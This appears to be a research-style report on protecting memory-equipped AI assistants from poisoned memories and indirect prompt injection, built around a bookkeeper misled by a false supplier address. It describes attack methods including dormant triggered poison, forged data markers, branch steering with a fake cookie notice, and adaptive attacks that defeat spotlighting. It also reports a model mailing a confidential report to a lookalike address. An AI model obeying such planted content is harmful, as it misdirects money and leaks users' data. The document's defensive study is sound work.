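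In a benchmark of 2,700 synthetic tasks, trust ranking by itself did little against poisoned memories. Attacks using them succeeded 34.89% of the time with trust ranking but no check before the agent acted, compared with 30.89% for a plain shared memory that ranked by similarity. With the check on and the trust scores off, none succeeded. Removing the trust scores raised the overall rate of unsafe actions from 1.52% to 8.56%, but the check also uses those scores, so the difference can't all be attributed to ranking.

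Gao and colleagues tested source ranking without other defences. They multiplied each entry's relevance by 1.0 if it came from the original context, 0.9 for summaries, 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for tool outputs and 0.3 for messages from other agents. The agent received the top three entries. Overall, the poison's success rate fell from 62.55% to 52.42%, but the effect depended heavily on the type of attack:

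| Type of poison | Success, no defence | Success, source ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful entry | 45.37% | 43.70% |
| Several entries combined | 51.73% | 17.04% |
| Dormant until a matching request | 76.72% | 71.79% |

An attack that combines several entries needs all of them in the results, so a discount for low trust can defeat it by pushing out just one. The discount may have little effect on a single entry about exactly the right subject, such as the bookkeeper's false notice, because that entry may have no serious competition for one of the three places.

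The weight given to summaries may also have let some poison through. In one of the three memory designs that Gao and colleagues tested, the software wrote summaries that mixed the original context with the poison, then gave them a weight of 0.9. A screen history consists largely of summaries, so weighting entries by type would repeat the mistake on a larger scale, and the weight has to come from the sources behind each claim instead.

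*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports a much better result for an on-device agent with a small memory. Adding origin to its scoring cut the success rate of injected entries from about 80% to zero, and forging origins raised it only to 30%. But the scoring kept every injected entry below a trust threshold, so it works more like a ban than a ranking. That would suit a screen history only if most of the useful entries came from trusted sources.

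### Limiting or separating untrusted entries

Karunanidhi suggests capping how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources. Poisoned memories could then not exceed that share, however closely they matched the request, and genuine evidence from untrusted sources could still be retrieved. Karunanidhi has not built or tested such a cap.

The cap would have to be tight. In the original experiment, three false exchanges per question cut accuracy to 0.3000, and they filled only 3 of the 15 places, which a 20% cap would have allowed. A cap of one place would admit only the closest untrusted entry, but an attacker would write entries to take that place. The cap would help most when a trusted entry also contained the answer, because the model would at least receive both versions.

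A simple alternative is to search trusted and untrusted entries separately and give the model two lists with different headings. This guarantees room for both, but it depends on the model treating the lists differently.

Stronger designs keep untrusted text away from the main model. The separate store for candidate memories in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* is one example. In *PerMIT* (2026), a second model does the searching and can access only the entries labelled untrusted. The untrusted store may be too large to read at once, so this model starts with the search instruction and a few basic details. It then prints the store in slices and passes very long entries to further model calls, up to a fixed number of rounds. The main assistant receives a reference to the result rather than its text.

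This should stop an instruction in the bookkeeper's notice from reaching the assistant, but it doesn't help with a false fact in the same way. If the real address and the false one are both in the untrusted store, the second model can still pick the wrong one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes *PerMIT*'s machine-checked proof as covering the integrity of actions and, for a fixed transcript, of reasoning. That guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover whether the search finds the true address.

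### Letting old entries fade

Ranking newer memories higher could easily make the bookkeeper's problem worse, because the real address may have been in her records for years, while the false notice is a week old. Lin and colleagues warn that memory systems that keep whatever is recent or often used can preserve hostile entries and discard legitimate ones. If the assistant used the false address every month, each use would make that entry count as recent again.

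Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, proposes that confidence should fade instead. The system, called Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. Without new evidence, the probabilities drift towards being equal:

p after t days = λᵗ × p + (1 − λᵗ) ÷ n

Here p is the starting probability of one value, n is the number of possible values, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of fading. Suppose the system gives the false address a probability of 90% and the real one 10%, with λ = 0.98. After 30 days, the probabilities are about 72% and 28%. The false address will always lead, because the formula never changes the order. Fading could prompt the assistant to ask for confirmation once its confidence fell far enough, but it can't correct the mistake without new evidence.

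Singh's main benchmark never triggered the fading, so there is no evidence on whether it works. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* also proposes decay, in the hope that a poisoned memory would gradually recover, and Gao and colleagues leave decay to future work. An expiry date only for unconfirmed claims, as in the label proposed earlier, seems safer for a screen history but is also untested.

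### Agreement between sources

Counting agreeing entries is a poor test because an attacker can supply the entries. Singh simulated a fact supported by four trusted reports, then added false reports from an untrusted source. A memory that followed the majority resisted three false reports but failed every time with ten. Nous, which limited each report's reliability to the trust level of its source, resisted 50 false reports.

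The limit worked because Nous treats a report from an unreliable source as evidence against the claim. With two possible values, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds of the reported value by r ÷ (1 − r). The untrusted source's reliability was set at 0.2, so each repetition multiplied the claim's odds by 0.25. The protection failed once the source's reliability rose above about 0.55, which fits the formula, since a report raises the odds only when r is above 0.5.

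Ranking by trust also penalises true reports from untrusted sources. When Singh sent correct updates through a source with a reliability of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The supplier's genuine email about a move could therefore make the assistant more confident in the old address. The defence also assumed that trust levels were correct. When a trusted tool passed on the false claim after picking it up elsewhere, the attack succeeded every time.

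A reliable second source helps much more. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave agents a false memory that a user called Alice was an administrator, and asked them to decide on her access requests. When the agents could also check an accurate staff directory, all three models tested made the right decision every time. The directory was correct by design, so the result doesn't cover a second source that is also wrong or poisoned. For the bookkeeper, the second source could be the company's supplier records.

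Genuine memories on the same subject can also help. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested an attack that made a medical records agent look up the wrong patient. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory, but 6.67% of the time with six genuine memories stored, two of them about the right patient. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 52.94% to zero. This is encouraging for cases where the bookkeeper deals with a supplier often, but the test used only one pair of patients and ranked memories by how many characters differed from the request, which is a cruder measure than similarity of meaning.

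Some methods rely on agreement between passages when the model answers. Lin and colleagues describe one that answers from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. It guarantees a minimum quality if only a limited number of passages are corrupt, but it needs several good passages to outweigh the bad ones. A screen history might hold only one entry with a new supplier's address, or three summaries of the same hostile page. Software should therefore count independent sources rather than entries. Louck's requirement that those sources also be trusted would stop an attacker from creating agreement simply by putting up more pages.

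### Showing where a memory came from

Telling the model where a claim came from is easy, but it doesn't seem to work well. Kwon worded the false claim about Alice in seven ways and tested five models. When the claim was stated flatly, all five wrongly approved 81% of requests. Adding that "a user states" it made almost no difference to four of the models, although Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong approvals fell to 47%. Doubtful wording had a much larger effect. Adding "probably" reduced wrong approvals to between 0% and 40%.

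This favours summaries that preserve a speaker's doubts, but fraudsters rarely express any. The false notice says plainly that the office has moved.

An explicit warning can leave many wrong approvals in place or stop the model from deciding at all. In a test with the memory system Mem0, tagging the memory as unverified reduced wrong approvals from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. In a similar test, an instruction not to trust the memory eliminated wrong approvals. But when Kwon gave the models a correct memory with the same instruction, all five declined to decide in every case, so a screen history with that warning on most of its entries would be of little use.

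The bookkeeper might make better use of the source than the model does. Before sending the invoice, the assistant could tell her that the address comes from a webpage she viewed last Monday and differs from the one she used last month. She knows whether she expected the supplier to move, and she can phone to check. There seems to be no published test of whether users of a screen history would act on such a warning, and they would probably start to ignore it if it appeared with every answer. The warning makes most sense when an untrusted entry would determine where money or documents go.

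## Can the assistant use an untrusted memory without obeying it?

A warning about a doubtful address only helps if the bookkeeper reads it. Developers can also try to build an assistant that reads the false notice but doesn't use it to decide where to send the invoice. They can ask or train the model to ignore instructions in other people's text, or write software that restricts what such text can affect. Only the software can offer a guarantee, and that guarantee doesn't cover every case.

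### Marking text as data

The easiest measure to add is spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should distrust. In a common version, described in *RAISED* (2026), the software puts every tool result between two markers, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. An assistant could mark retrieved memories the same way. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool result.

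*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reports how often attacks succeeded against three open models:

| Model | No defence | Markers around tool results | User's request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.45% | 23.29% | 14.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.23% | 13.17% | 11.80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.82% | 25.08% | 16.86% |

Neither measure greatly reduced the models' ability to complete tasks. Without an attack, two of the models completed more tasks than before, and the third's completion rate fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. The measures are therefore worth using, but they were tested against attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that a standard set of attacks had success rates as low as 1% against both methods, but that success rose above 95% once a search program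 refined the attacks. Competition participants also found 265 attacks that beat spotlighting and 178 that beat sandwiching. One successful attack presented the hostile steps as something the assistant had to do before it could complete the user's task, so repeating the task did not help.

An attacker may also try to forge the markers so that hostile text appears to be outside them. *LTBD* (2026) trains special markers that work through the model's internal representation of them, so copying their visible form isn't enough. In its tests, forged markers gave attackers almost no advantage over a plain injection.

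Better markers wouldn't solve the bookkeeper's main problem, though. According to *PARSE* (2026), spotlighting gives the model no signal when hostile text reads like ordinary document content. The false notice contains no instruction, so a model can ignore every instruction between the markers and still use the address.

### Training models to ignore third parties

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains that the developer's rules come first, and that the model should follow user requests and tool results only where they don't conflict with those rules. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists this training among the company's defences but calls resistance to prompt injection "a hard, open problem". Nasr and colleagues included trained models in their study, and none of the 12 defences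 they tested withstood adaptive attacks.

Newer models can be much harder to fool. Seip and colleagues chose ten attacks that they considered hard and tried them on two Claude models, with Anthropic's safety classifiers on. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a confidential sales report to someone whose email address resembled a colleague's. These failures are similar to the bookkeeper's case, because the model was trying to do what the user had asked.

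*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that training can even help the attacker if the software puts memories in the highly trusted system prompt. In the paper's test, a single email planted an instruction that stayed dormant until the user mentioned a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The assistant then forwarded the user's message to the attacker. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory.

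*PerMIT* reports results on the same benchmark for other models with no defence. The attack never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its success rate reached 20% against GPT-5.4 and 80% against Kimi K2.5 with some types of memory. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests small samples, but the choice of model clearly matters a lot. Moving memories out of the system prompt should also help and takes little work.

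### Separating the planner from the reader

Defenses that rely on prompts or training still have one model both read the hostile text and decide what to do about it. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting these jobs between two models. A planner receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A reader sees that text, but has no tools and can only answer questions about it. The software can pass the reader's answer to a tool without showing it to the planner.

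Under this design, an injection can't add a tool call, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains, but it can make an answer wrong. A wrong answer would be enough to misdirect the invoice. If the planner's instructions were to look up the supplier's address and send the invoice there, the reader could return the false address from memory, and the software would use it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore keeps track of where each value came from. This is information-flow control, meaning rules outside the model that limit which actions data of a given trust level may influence. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

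1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the reader extracts it, and the interpreter stores the answer with a tag.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules.

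For example, a rule could forbid taking an email's recipient from a webpage. The reader might still return the false address, but the interpreter would block any email to it. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one.

Writing the whole program in advance is awkward when later steps depend on what the assistant finds. *PerMIT* cites AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks on which CaMeL reportedly had zero utility.

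FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything derived from several pieces gets the least trusted label among them. In the basic rule, a consequential tool call may go ahead only if

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument n) = T

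Here ℓ is a label, and ⊔ gives the less trusted of two labels, so one untrusted argument blocks the call. Developers can loosen the rule for particular tools. For example, the assistant's decision to send a message and the recipient must be trusted, but the text need not be.

If the planner read an untrusted result, all its later decisions would be untrusted too. FIDES prevents this by storing the result in a variable and giving the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool unread, or have the reader answer a question about it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A developer may decide that a yes-or-no answer carries too little information to be dangerous.

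With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Under the same rules, it completed 8% more tasks than a simple one-model planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the rules off, practical attacks worked again, so using separate models isn't enough without the rules.

### Keeping the labels between sessions

*MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. A note saved from a webpage would therefore have no label when a later run retrieved it, unless the memory system had stored the label with the note.

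Das and colleagues tested a simple way to let an assistant use untrusted memories without obeying them. Their software marks any memory written after the assistant has read outside content. If a later session retrieves a marked memory, the assistant can't send email for the rest of that session. No attack succeeded, but the rule also blocked tasks in which the assistant had to read email and then send some. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a memory that searches past conversations, average task completion fell from 99% to 71%, and at least one of the seven types of task failed completely.

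For a screen history, this rule would almost ban sending email, since nearly every session would retrieve something another person wrote. *AgentKernel* (2026) also considers session-wide labels too restrictive for interactive agents. It labels each memory separately, and accepts that an attacker who confuses the software about a memory's source might get that memory too permissive a label.

### When the assistant works from a screen

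An assistant that clicks and types has to look at the screen, which normally contains untrusted text. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, have the planner write its whole program before any screen content is read. A separate vision model then finds buttons and reports what is on the screen. The program therefore needs a branch for each thing that might appear, such as a cookie banner. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for the text-based tasks in AgentDojo.

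The isolation made the agent much less capable. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 28.4% on the first attempt and 56.9% within five attempts.

The researchers also got round it with an attack they call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site. Checking the vision model's answers against the page's code or a second model didn't reliably prevent this.

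*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the planner a page with the untrusted regions covered. The planner can query a reader about a covered region, but the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. On ten websites that the researchers built and labelled themselves, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. No attack succeeded in a separate test.

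A restricted format keeps out instructions but not false values, as with the earlier patterns for prices and dates. An email address fits none of the permitted formats, so the assistant would have to ask the user to approve it as free text.

### Endorsing a value

Seip and colleagues want the assistant to use such values without asking the user each time. Their system raises a value from untrusted to trusted only after checking it against independent trusted sources, which is called endorsement. The check has three steps:

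1. A component that never sees the candidate value works out what the value should be, using only trusted sources. The result can be a single value, a short list or a pattern.
2. Ordinary code compares the candidate with this expectation after removing trivial differences in format.
3. If they match, the software labels the value trusted and shows it to the planner. Otherwise the planner can't read it or use it in a consequential action.

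The candidate has to stay hidden in the first step because its text could otherwise influence the check. If someone asked a second model whether a software package was the right one, an attacker could put a claim that it was in the package's name. When the candidate is hidden, an attacker can still make the check fail but can't choose the value that passes.

The trusted source depends on the value. For a colleague's address, it is a contact book kept between tasks. For some software, it is a package registry where only approved maintainers can add names. A registry open to everyone isn't enough, because the attacker could register a package there.

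The table compares this system with an unprotected agent and the researchers' version of CaMeL for computer use. All three used Qwen3.8-27B as the planner.

| Test | Measure | Unprotected | CaMeL for computer use | With endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile steps mixed into the task (65 tasks) | Attacks succeeded | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | Tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| False value in place of the real one (78 tasks) | Attacks succeeded | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
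| | Tasks completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary computer tasks (36 tasks) | Tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary website tasks (99 tasks) | Tasks completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

The difference between 86.2% and 18.5% is a large improvement, and the gap was similar with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner (81.5% against 27.7%). With no attacker, however, the system with endorsement completed only a little over half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent, partly because some tasks depended on information that no trusted source could confirm. With Luna, successful runs also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times after allowing for caching.

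The zeros are encouraging but don't prove that attacks can't succeed. The researchers ran 185 adversarial tasks, 42 of which aren't shown in the table. If one attack in 100 worked and the tasks were independent, 185 tasks would still produce no successes about 16% of the time. The researchers also designed their checks around these tasks, and treated GitHub as a trusted reference although strangers can publish there. Other kinds of work would probably need new checks.

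The tests with false values are the most relevant to the bookkeeper. In some, the agent had to email a sales report to a colleague while an attacker tried to divert it with a message from a lookalike address. In others, it had to collect invoices from named suppliers while an impostor sent a fake one. With endorsement, the agent never used the false value. When it couldn't finish a task, it still didn't do what the attacker wanted.

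### "Send the invoice to the supplier I was reading about"

These experiments checked values on the current screen. None of the papers tested this approach on a stored screen history, so the following application is an inference.

Suppose the bookkeeper makes this request a week after seeing the false notice. She hasn't named the supplier, so the assistant needs its memory to work out whom she means. It could proceed as follows:

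1. The planner receives her request and the names in her contact list, but no text from memory.
2. The reader searches the memory and picks one name from that list. It can't return an address or a name of its own.
3. The assistant asks her whether she means that supplier.
4. Once she agrees, ordinary software takes the address from the contact list and attaches the invoice from her accounting records.

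The false address never becomes the recipient, however convincing the notice is. In Xu and colleagues' system, a confirmed memory can't raise the trust level of an unrelated value, so a genuine memory that she deals with this supplier wouldn't make the new address trustworthy.

The assistant asks the question in the third step because a hostile page could still influence which name the reader picks. Seip and colleagues argue that even a single bit can steer an assistant down the wrong branch. Here, the worst result would be sending an invoice to another of her real suppliers. That would be embarrassing and might reveal prices, but it is much better than sending the invoice to a fraudster. If she named the supplier in her request, the assistant could skip the question.

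This works only if an attacker can't alter the contact list. If the assistant could add contacts from its memories, or if the email program saved the address of everyone who wrote to the bookkeeper, the attacker could get the false address into the list and wait for it to be used. Only the bookkeeper, or a process she trusts, should be able to change a supplier's entry.

The list can also be out of date, so the software should still tell her when the list conflicts with an address in memory. If the supplier isn't in the list, the assistant should stop and ask.

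### Asking the user to confirm

When software can't check a value, the usual answer is to ask the user. OpenAI says it often designs agents to ask before they complete a purchase or send an email. On sensitive websites, its Watch Mode pauses the agent if the user leaves the tab. OpenAI advises users to check that the action looks right, but the false address would be the only thing wrong with the email.

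User confirmation restores lost abilities. When Nikolić and colleagues let the reader return free text that the user had approved, agents on a copy of GitLab completed as many tasks as unprotected agents.

Frequent requests can also lead users to approve them without reading them. Costa and colleagues and Seip and colleagues both warn of this confirmation fatigue, but neither group measured it. If the bookkeeper's assistant sent 20 emails a day and asked about each one, the bookkeeper would get about 5,000 requests in a working year, nearly all for harmless emails. As with warnings about a memory's source, she would be more likely to read the request if it appeared only for a new or changed address.

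*PerMIT* prompts for approval at most once for each combination of user, value and tool. This reduces the number of prompts but makes a careless approval more harmful. If the bookkeeper approved the false address for email, the assistant could use it there again without another prompt, even for a different purpose.

*PerMIT* also tested a confirmation step that approves everything, roughly as a completely fatigued user would. At most 10% of attacks succeeded with any of the four models. However, those attacks were designed to make the assistant leak private information. If the assistant proposed the false address, such a user would approve it too.

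A model can do the confirming instead. In *PerMIT*'s tests, no attack succeeded when the assistant's own model made these decisions. Average task completion was 83% to 93%, compared with 89% to 97% when the confirmation step accepted everything. But the model sees the value it is judging, which Seip and colleagues' method avoids, and *PerMIT* leaves open whether attackers could write text that persuades the model.

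### False answers

Information-flow control blocks prohibited actions, but answering a question usually isn't prohibited. FIDES treats replies to the user as inconsequential by default, and Seip and colleagues let the assistant show the user an untrusted value without endorsing it. So, as with Louck's proof, the assistant can still tell the bookkeeper the false address if she asks for it.

She might then type that address into her next request. The software would treat it as trusted because it came from her, and the assistant would send the invoice to the fraudster. To prevent this, the software would have to carry over the address's untrusted label, as it would for an email sent from her account.

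The text of a message is vulnerable in a similar way. Under the looser FIDES rule for messages, the assistant may email untrusted text to a trusted person. If the bookkeeper asked it to send a colleague the supplier's details, the colleague would receive the wrong address in an email that appeared to come from the bookkeeper.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes labelling replies to users as outputs too, with an optional rule that the assistant may draw only on sources suitable for that output. Costa and colleagues' design also allows checks before the assistant replies. But if every answer from a screen history required trusted sources, the assistant couldn't tell the bookkeeper much about what she had read, and answering those questions is the main reason to keep a screen history. It would be more practical to require a trusted source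 only for answers containing payment details or contact addresses, and to show where other answers came from.
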